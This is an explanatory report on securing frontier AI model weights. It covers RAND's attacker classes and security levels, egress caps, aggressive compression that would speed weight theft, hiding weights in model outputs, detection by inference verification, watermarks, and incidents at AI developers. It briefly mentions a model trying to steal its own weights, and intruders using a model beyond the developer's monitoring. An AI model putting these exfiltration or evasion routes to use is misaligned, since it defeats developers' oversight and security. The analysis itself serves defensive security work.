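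OpenAI, Anthropic and the government have not said which standards the findings affect, or whether the findings break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relays a more detailed *New York Times* report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, Anthropic found a flaw in October in elliptic curve cryptography, a common way of protecting data online, and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November.

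If the report is right, Anthropic had the finding to itself for about a month. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given secret within a month is about 0.5%. The case therefore suggests that a secret found with a leading model can stay exclusive for much less time than BUSBY's exploits, at least when another company is testing a similar model on similar problems.

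One case is not enough to estimate a rate of rediscovery. Each company may have other findings that nobody has matched, and the public would be less likely to hear about those. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not say whether they had found the same weakness, and if the weaknesses were different, this was not a rediscovery.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's researchers knew there was something to find. Ablon and Bogart note that an experienced exploit developer can often find a flaw after hearing only that one exists in a particular piece of code. The same could be true of a mathematician with a strong model. If so, the press reports about elliptic curves have given everyone a hint.

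A match between two American companies also does not show how soon a Chinese laboratory could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", but they gave no evidence of foreign progress, and they were arguing against slowing research of the kind they do.

The length of the lead matters more here than for an ordinary software flaw, because a patch cannot fix the underlying mathematics. Everyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to different ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. That could still be almost seven months after the announcement, and most organisations will presumably be slower.

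### What a thief gains from a short lead

If a rival is seven months behind, stealing a model on the day it is finished gains it about seven months, and stealing it later gains less. A state with a strong AI laboratory of its own would soon have a comparable model anyway, so theft mainly saves it time. But theft also saves most of the development cost, much as Buckeye got a powerful exploit cheaply by copying the NSA's.

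The early months are especially valuable to an attacker because defenders have had the least time to prepare. Someone with a stolen copy of Mythos Preview in April could have searched the same software as Anthropic and probably found many of the same flaws before the makers fixed them.

A few months with a stolen model might also give the thief zero-days that stay usable long after rivals have caught up with the model. Half of the BUSBY exploits in the survival estimate were still secret after about five years. Zero-days found with a stolen model would probably not last as long, because defenders can now search the same code with comparable models.

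## Expert threat models: who could steal model weights, and how

A resentful employee, a criminal gang and an intelligence agency might all want to steal a leading model, but a developer would need quite different defences against each. The usual vocabulary for those defences comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways of reaching a model's weights, and describes a level of protection to match each class.

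They concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip most of the work of building a model. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo estimated that this would save hundreds of millions of dollars or more, based on what GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost to train. Running a model, by contrast, usually cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

### How RAND made its estimates

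RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at AI developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

Nevo's team also searched for real attacks. They kept a method on their list if they found a public example, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

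The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, commented on drafts and debated the results in workshops. Most assessed fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are the RAND team's estimate of the experts' central view, not a mathematical average. The team discarded an expert's estimate if known cases contradicted it.

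### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND groups the methods of stealing model weights, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. Most of the examples come from ordinary hacking and espionage, because few people have yet had reason to steal a model.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hackers got into the password company LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the patch |
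| Compromising credentials | 4 | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 by sending its staff deceptive messages |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged the digital passes that open Microsoft cloud accounts |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A thief stole a laptop that held copies of records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members |
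| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A user of MathGPT, which turned questions into computer code, got it to write code that exposed the application's internal settings |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | State-linked groups used USB drives to get malicious software into air-gapped networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners at a London bank installed devices that recorded keystrokes |
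| Supply chain | 3 | Hackers reached the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 for sending military information to China in return for bribes |

A real attack would usually combine several of these methods. An attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use a security flaw to gain wider access, and then look for a forgotten backup of the weights. RAND warns that strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, since attackers often need only one gap.

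Two of the AI-specific vectors, distillation and model extraction, need no break-in. In model extraction, an attacker works out the weights themselves from a large number of the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. Some of the experts thought extracting a whole model would be very easy, while others thought it was obviously impossible.

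### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines its classes, which it calls operational capacities, by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
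| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

The two highest classes also have resources that money alone cannot buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND thought the leading states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer therefore has to consider how much a state wants its model as well as how capable that state is.

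Insiders fit the scale poorly. They usually have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, but they start with access that a syndicate would have to gain. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

### Which class can do what

The team scored each vector from 1 to 5 for every class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%.

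| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch the target has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and willing insiders | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
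| Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores assume an average technology company with only basic protection, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so they are not the chances of stealing a model. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as an air gap, the scores assume the company has that defence.

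Low scores can also understate the overall risk, because each one describes a single operation. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

Nine vectors score 1 for all classes up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state classes, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. They include getting an agent hired, reading secrets from a machine's electrical or radio emissions, and using investments to gain leverage over the company. A firm that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against any of them.

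The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about what states can do, especially about emissions and large supplies of zero-days. They agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that guarding against them deserved a good deal of effort.

### The five security levels

A system at a given security level can probably stop the attacker class of the same number, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

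| Level | Must stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs, limits on shared accounts, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only, physical security keys for login, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
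| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Egress limits in hardware, encryption of weights even while in use, hardware protection for logs, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematical proofs that key hardware works as intended, very few permitted suppliers, eight independent layers |

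RAND's SL2 is mainly good security practice applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL3 deals with insiders by preventing them from copying the weights. Researchers may need to query or adjust a model, but they seldom need the file itself, so the company can give staff software that carries out only approved tasks and has no command for exporting the weights. SL3 also reduces the number of people with any access. Some experts insisted on a limit of a few dozen people, while others thought so drastic a cut unnecessary or impractical.

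At SL4 the company stops relying on software for its most important protections. An attacker with two zero-days might get past one monitoring program, but an attacker with fifty might get past all of them. Hardware that physically limits how much data can leave per hour is harder to defeat. The experts argued heatedly over these egress limits too. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

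### Why SL5 takes years

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard. It covers the parts a developer would have to start years in advance, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting.

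Under the draft, a developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so copying the weights out would take too long even if nobody noticed. Staff must test and digitally sign all code before it enters an enclave, and nobody can write and run new code inside one.

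The buildings follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. They have shielding against radio signals, entrances with two interlocking doors, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Much of this has to go into the walls and wiring, so a company can't quickly add it to an existing data centre.

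Chips take even longer to change. The draft requires AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and can lock out the computer they are plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of this, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. Designers have to include such features before a chip goes to the factory, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence that generation.

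Thiergart and colleagues admit several gaps. They propose five tiers of staff vetting but doubt that a private company can investigate people thoroughly enough without government help. They have no reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on the models. They are also unsure whether any encrypted link between sites can withstand an attack by a top state. If none can, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft also treats a model that tries to steal its own weights as a kind of insider, against which most of the same defences would work.

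The design mainly suits a company that uses its best model internally, for example to automate AI research, because an isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet. The design could protect the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Mythos 5.2, whose weights Anthropic also uses to run a public product. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models, with links that carry data in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software, so even these buildings would poorly suit a product that changes every few months.

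### Hardware that never releases the weights

Because a model can run entirely on its owner's machines, engineers could build a sealed device that computes with the weights without ever releasing them. Similar devices already exist for encryption keys, and in 2024 RAND recommended developing a version for AI.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep data secret while the chip works on it, came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Two years earlier, RAND's experts had overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing but thought it was not yet ready for everyday use. The gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in current chips suggest that it is still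 not ready for SL5.

Neither idea ranked among the six most cost-effective, presumably because new hardware is expensive. Specifications for top-tier security tests ranked second, and three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests. The authors disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Bias is less of a concern for the hardware rankings because the disclosed interests are in testing, auditing and monitoring.

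### Ideas leak differently from weights

Even a perfect device for protecting weights would not protect the knowledge of how to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including former employees, people who draw secrets out of staff in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

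Weights are a huge file that a company can keep in one place, whereas an insight may exist in code, meeting notes, slides and several people's heads at once. Some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences, so an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network, would not stop them from leaking. Participants in the study's workshop thought that the idea behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

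The experts judged that even OC1 attackers could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and departing staff, because these depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the thief's skill. AI tools add another route. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase might reveal a restricted technique to an employee not permitted to see it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentation their main defence and tighten it at each of five levels, which match RAND's attacker classes. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The top two could mean isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and who they talk to. These measures would probably disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to share ideas far more often than to copy a model.

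Whether it is worse to lose a model's weights or its training methods depends on the thief. Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to an organization with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but that organization can use it in every later model. Better methods roughly halved the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival could gain a lot from stealing a few of them. A criminal group would want the weights, while a state with a strong AI laboratory might prefer the methods.

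### Placing the leaks in RAND's scheme

RAND's list of attack vectors cites Vault 7, EternalBlue and EpMe as evidence that states hold or acquire zero-days. The thefts of these tools can also be classified by which of RAND's security levels would have stopped the same person from taking a model.

| Case | Closest vectors | Attacker class | Level with relevant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault 7 | Willing insider, expanding access, less secure copies | OC3 | SL3, with SL4's protection for logs |
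| Trenchant | Willing insider, crossing an air gap | OC3, with a buyer that supplied a state | SL3 for weights; perhaps only SL5 for exploit code |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Anything from OC3 to OC5 | Unknown |

SL3 requires that several people approve sensitive actions and that unusual actions trigger automatic alerts. Either measure might have stopped Schulte from restoring his administrator rights and copying the CIA's backups. At SL4, hardware would also have protected the logs he deleted.

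The CIA's network is hard to place on RAND's scale. Its isolation from other networks resembles an SL5 measure, but its shared passwords and poor records put it below SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, the isolation would not have raised the network's rating.

The Williams case is a harder test of these security levels. SL3's most important measure, letting staff use a file without copying it, suits weights because hardly anyone needs to read them, but exploit developers have to read and edit their code all day. Exploits are also small, so an egress limit meant to stop the theft of an enormous model would not have blocked them. In both respects, exploits resemble algorithmic insights more than weights. SL5 would have subjected Williams, the company's general manager, to supervision and device inspections, which might have worked if the company had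 enforced them on someone so senior.

Williams's case also casts some doubt on the score for air gaps. RAND gave OC3, the class that includes insiders, only a 20% to 40% chance of crossing one, but Williams did it repeatedly with a portable drive. The experts were probably thinking of outsiders, since the description of this attack is mostly about getting malicious software into an isolated network.

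The relevant security level for the Shadow Brokers leak depends on unpublished facts about how the tools left the NSA. It is SL3 if an employee took them, and probably SL5 if a foreign service broke into the agency. If an operator left them on a machine outside the agency, none of the levels fits well, because they are designed for secrets that can stay inside the organization.

### How reliable are the levels?

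RAND's scores are untested forecasts. Testing them would require counting attempts as well as successes, and companies and states hide both. RAND argues that counting known attacks would be worse than asking experts, because its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason to ask experts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their estimates.

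At least one part of the forecast is out of date. The team marked seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly, including deceiving employees and all five AI-specific attacks, but it did not mark zero-days. Two years later, Mythos Preview was finding zero-days in large numbers, at a cost well within an OC3 budget. An OC3 group with a comparable model would now probably deserve a score above 2 for a large supply of zero-days. The class definitions are also out of date, since a few people with such a model may be able to do work that used to take a large team.

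The scores are also less precise than they look because RAND defines them in two ways. A note to the table says they describe an arbitrary attacker from each class, but the accompanying text says they describe the attacker best able to carry out the attack. The difference is large in OC3, which includes both a junior employee with a grudge and a world-famous criminal group.

A single scale for money, skill, access and patience also fits some attackers poorly. An insider working for a foreign state, for example, has OC3's access and OC5's resources. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification and advises companies to choose the closest class, then adjust for what they know about their own attackers. It also puts every measure against either insiders or criminal groups into SL3, so that a company at that level should have some protection from both.

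Experts disagree most over whether any security level can keep out a determined state. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. These views are so far apart that a midpoint between them is not very informative. The leaks slightly support the pessimists, since intelligence agencies with long experience of secrecy lost their tools, but the CIA's network was too poorly run to show what good security can do.

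RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. It says that its lists of measures are not a standard and should not replace the judgement of a company's security team. The lists are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a system is secure. A developer without SL3's measures is probably vulnerable to theft by its own staff. A developer with all of SL5's measures would be harder for a state to steal from, but nobody can say how much harder.

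## Experiments and calculations: moving weights out of a data centre

The FreeBSD exploit that Mythos Preview wrote is little more than 1,000 bytes long. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 2 terabytes, more than a billion times as much. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their models, but RAND estimated in 2024 that the leading ones were terabytes in size and expected them to grow.

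A model takes much longer to send out of a network than an exploit, which can fit in a single email. The developer therefore has a chance to notice and stop the transfer, or to make it so slow that the theft is not worthwhile. Egress limits are based on this idea, and RAND's scheme requires them from SL4 upwards.

### The case for a cap

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, however they broke in. To limit such theft, the developer doesn't have to predict which flaw an intruder will use or which employee they will deceive.

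Limiting uploads is difficult because a model in service has to send its answers out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from February 2024, argues that all the text a leading model ever writes may take up little more space than the model itself, or less after compression. If a future 100-terabyte model wrote a short book for everyone on earth, it would produce about 800 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size.

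To compress text that far, the developer would keep a weaker model outside the protected area to predict the strong model's output. The strong model would send only what the weaker one could not predict. In a small experiment this brought text below 1 bit per token, but at 1 bit per token the books would be as large as the model. The author thought there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

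Anthropic introduced what it called "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, along with Claude Opus 4. The controls monitor for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. They are part of a set of measures aimed mainly at attackers without state backing. Anthropic did not say how low it set the limits on outgoing traffic, but it said that setting them had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

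The hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard works only if the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send, as Thiergart and colleagues note. Otherwise the developer needs different controls.

### How small a stolen model can be

The amount of data a thief has to move depends on how far the weights can be compressed, as well as on how many there are. Developers already store weights less precisely to make models cheaper to run, and can go from 16 bits per weight to about 4 with little loss in quality. They can't go much further, because they need to run the compressed model quickly for every customer. A thief could compress the weights more, because they only have to unpack the stolen copy once and can spend weeks repairing it.

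Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this difference matters. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list of patterns, which takes far less space. After unpacking the model, they trained it further to repair the damage from compression. They used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and measured quality mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

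| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 48.5 | 22.0 |

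Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, and write elsewhere of going "well over" 16-fold with minimal trade-offs. Compared with the 16-bit original, 1.15 bits is 13.9-fold compression, and the only test score for compression beyond 16-fold shows a loss of 8 points. Compared with a 4-bit version, which a developer might well have on its servers, the compression is only about 3.5-fold.

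Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original model had needed. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

The larger model did much worse, perhaps because it had only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues nevertheless think that large models may be easier to compress, and suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The 160-fold figure is a conjecture based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

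About 14-fold compression with a small loss in quality is more credible. Using a different method, *PocketLLM* (2025) also reports an "acceptable" loss at 16-fold compression after further training. But Brown and colleagues measured test scores only on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and a multiple-choice test may miss damage that matters to a thief. Writing an exploit takes many steps, and a slightly damaged model could go wrong at any of them.

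### Two hundred days or twelve

Suppose a developer stores a trillion-weight model in a 2-terabyte file and lets 10 gigabytes a day leave its data centre. An intruder would need at least 200 days to take the file out, even using the whole allowance. Compressing the file 16-fold would cut this to 12.5 days, or about 14 at the 13.9-fold compression that Brown and colleagues measured. To restore the 200 days against 16-fold compression, the developer would have to lower the cap to 625 megabytes a day.

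The last column of the table shows how many customers each cap could serve. It uses Brown and colleagues' estimate that an average user receives about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day.

| Form of the weights | Size | Time to leave at 10 GB a day | Cap that restores 200 days | Text users served under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 10 GB a day | 333,000 |
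| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 50 days | 2.5 GB a day | 83,000 |
| 16-fold compression | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 625 MB a day | 21,000 |
| 160-fold compression (conjecture) | 12.5 GB | 1.25 days | 62.5 MB a day | 2,100 |

A service with 100 million daily users would send out about 3 terabytes of text a day, which is larger than the entire model. Every cap in the table is far too low for that. Images would add much more, since one picture is about 50 times as large as the text one user receives in a day. A developer could generate pictures and speech on separate machines, so that the servers with the main model send only text.

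The cap also has to apply to the total across all servers that hold the weights, because an intruder who controls a thousand servers could take a small piece of the model from each.

Two hundred days is close to the seven months between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber, so by the time a thief who needed that long had finished, rivals might already have a comparable model. The delay is less useful for catching the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives only an 18% chance over 200 days and about 1% over 12.5 days. Their rate is a guess. A slow theft is more likely to be caught only if somebody is looking for it, and Trenchant failed to notice Williams for 30 months.

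### Making a cap workable

Sending less data is one way to reduce the conflict with customers. Rinberg and colleagues compressed ordinary chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. For 100 million users, the compressed answers would still total about 300 gigabytes a day, nearly 500 times the 625-megabyte cap.

They also tried a much harsher limit, in which a weak model outside the protected area drafts an answer and the strong model inside may only reply yes or no to ten questions about it. On problems that the weak model had got wrong and a stronger one could solve, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers, depending on the test. The weak model often did nearly as well when it answered the questions itself, so much of the improvement came from it checking its own work. Under this limit, customers paying for the strong model would lose most of its benefit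 on hard problems.

Another approach is to check that the model's replies are genuine, rather than limit how much data can leave. An intruder who can't send the weights openly may hide them in the replies by subtly changing the choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, have a separate, trusted server repeat the calculation and flag words that the model would have been very unlikely to choose. With a 30-billion-weight model, this cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. They estimate that smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days, compared with about a day without the check.

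Compression would undo much of this gain too. If that terabyte consisted of 16-bit weights, a 16-fold smaller copy would cut the 200 days to about 12.5. A developer that bases its limits on the model's uncompressed size could therefore have far less time than it thinks.

Egress limits work best for withheld models. A model used only by a few hundred researchers, on machines inside the same protected area, needs to send out very little data. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June, and Anthropic might have been able to serve them under a fairly strict cap. It gave up much of this advantage when it used the same weights for Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, because any egress cap protecting those weights must now allow enough traffic to serve all of Fable's customers.

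### Three defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing a model so that it is harder to steal or easier to trace.

They first tried to make the weights harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model further with a penalty for weights that resembled one another. This made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress, and the results were noisy. If a stolen file grew by the same percentage, moving it out would take 13 or 14 days instead of the 12.5 in the example.

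The second defence keeps changing the weights. Some of these numbers can change together without altering the model's answers, just as rotating a map does not change the distances between towns. If the developer did this every few minutes, pieces stolen at different times would no longer fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief could largely reverse the changes. This was easy for a single layer, one of the stages through which a model processes text, but much harder for all the layers at once. They concluded that the defence is not enough on its own. Adding random noise made the pieces harder to realign, but it also lowered the model's test scores, and a skilled thief could probably filter it out.

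The third defence, a forensic watermark, helps trace a stolen model but does not prevent the theft. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a hidden message, such as the time and the data centre where that copy was running. If the model turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the message to learn which copy leaked. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, and Brown and colleagues could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They consider it the most promising of the three defences because it takes few resources and works reasonably well.

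That test was much gentler than the theft the paper describes. Repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-weight model took about 800 times as much training as that test used, and compression also discards the kind of fine detail that holds a watermark. The paper reports no test of whether the watermark survives the paper's own compression method or a thief's deliberate attempt to remove it.

A watermark that survived could still help trace a leak. Nobody has established where the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools, and a hidden record of time and place in each copy might have shown this. But the developer has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, which it couldn't do if a foreign agency quietly ran the model on its own machines.

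### Routes that a network cap does not cover

The 125-gigabyte copy is smaller than 180 gigabytes, the lowest estimate of what Schulte took from the CIA. Even the full 2 terabytes would fit on a portable drive, and a cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a drive out. Williams took Trenchant's code from a network with no internet connection. Brown and colleagues explicitly leave such insiders out of their calculations.

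Redwood Research accepts that physical theft would remain possible and suggests a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups and watch one another. It considers forcing thieves to come in person a big win. It is a big win against a hacker in another country, but a much smaller one against an employee already inside.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a chip altered during manufacture could leak a model by hiding it in ordinary Wi-Fi signals. The study covered only small wireless devices, and its largest model, at 22 megabytes, took almost two hours to leak, so the result is weak evidence about data centres.

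A cap at Anthropic's own data centre cannot protect an authorised copy of Fable 5.2 on a cloud company's machines. Every site with a copy needs its own cap, and the most weakly protected site determines how hard the model is to steal. If the developer sends the weights to those sites over the network, it must make an exception to its cap large enough for the whole model, and an intruder could try to exploit that exception.

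An intruder might not need to take the weights. Redwood Research notes that someone who had broken into the data centre could use the model there, without the developer's monitoring. They could ask it for exploits and leave with files small enough to stay under any of the caps in the table.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

RAND lists only two further requirements for using a stolen model: enough computing power to run it, and knowledge of its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. If the design is unusual, a thief who didn't also steal the developer's code needs programmers who can write software to run the model.

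Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because a model has to fit into the memory of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model would need two such servers at 16 bits per weight but only one at 4 bits. Each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, though companies also rent them out by the hour. The expense rules out most hobbyists but not a successful criminal gang.

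A heavily compressed copy is harder for a thief to use because it has to be repaired by training. Training takes several times as much memory as running the model, and it requires people who have trained large models before. Brown and colleagues did not measure how much repair a trillion-weight model would need. A state or a rival AI company could probably do the repair, but a criminal group might have to steal the larger 4-bit version, which in the example would take 50 days to move out of the data centre instead of 12.5.

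Once the model is running, using it takes much less skill. Anthropic engineers without security training got a working attack from Mythos Preview overnight. Someone with a stolen copy could also sell access over the internet, as developers do. The need for hardware therefore limits the number of groups that can run a stolen model much more than the number of people who can use one.

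## Incidents and security reviews at AI developers

No AI developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no such case as of December 2025, and none has come to light since. This is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. The CIA learned of Schulte's theft only when WikiLeaks published the files, and Trenchant learned of a theft only after a warning from the FBI. A state that copied a model could run it in its own data centre, where outsiders would not see it.

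Model weights have leaked after companies gave them to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Both companies had sent the files to machines they did not control, so neither leak required a break-in.

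The other known incidents involved internal messages, documents, staff accounts and code, or access to a model through its interface.

### Messages, documents and staff devices

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. Digital Trends reported that the company believed the attacker was one person with no ties to a foreign government and did not consider the breach a national security threat. It is hard to be sure who is behind a breach, as the unsolved Shadow Brokers leak shows. Staff discussions can contain algorithmic insights that fit into a few sentences, so the hacker could have learned something valuable without accessing the model weights.

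Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned in a memo that the intelligence services of countries such as China might be able to get into the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo.

In March 2026, Anthropic left internal documents about its Mythos model exposed, and outsiders read them before the company announced it. The documents described Mythos as Anthropic's most capable model yet and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks, according to *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026). They also revealed that early customers already had access. Nobody could have run the model from these documents, but potential thieves could learn that it existed and why it was worth stealing for at least eight days before the official announcement.

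That spring, hackers tampered with a popular open-source tool for developers and used it to reach two employees' devices on OpenAI's corporate network. Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* (2026) reported that they stole a limited number of internal credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data. Stolen credentials are a common first step in a larger attack, but the public record does not show what these would have opened or how quickly OpenAI cancelled them.

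### Mythos Preview through a contractor

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. In its August risk report, Anthropic described an incident that matches in month, model and route of access, so it is probably the same one.

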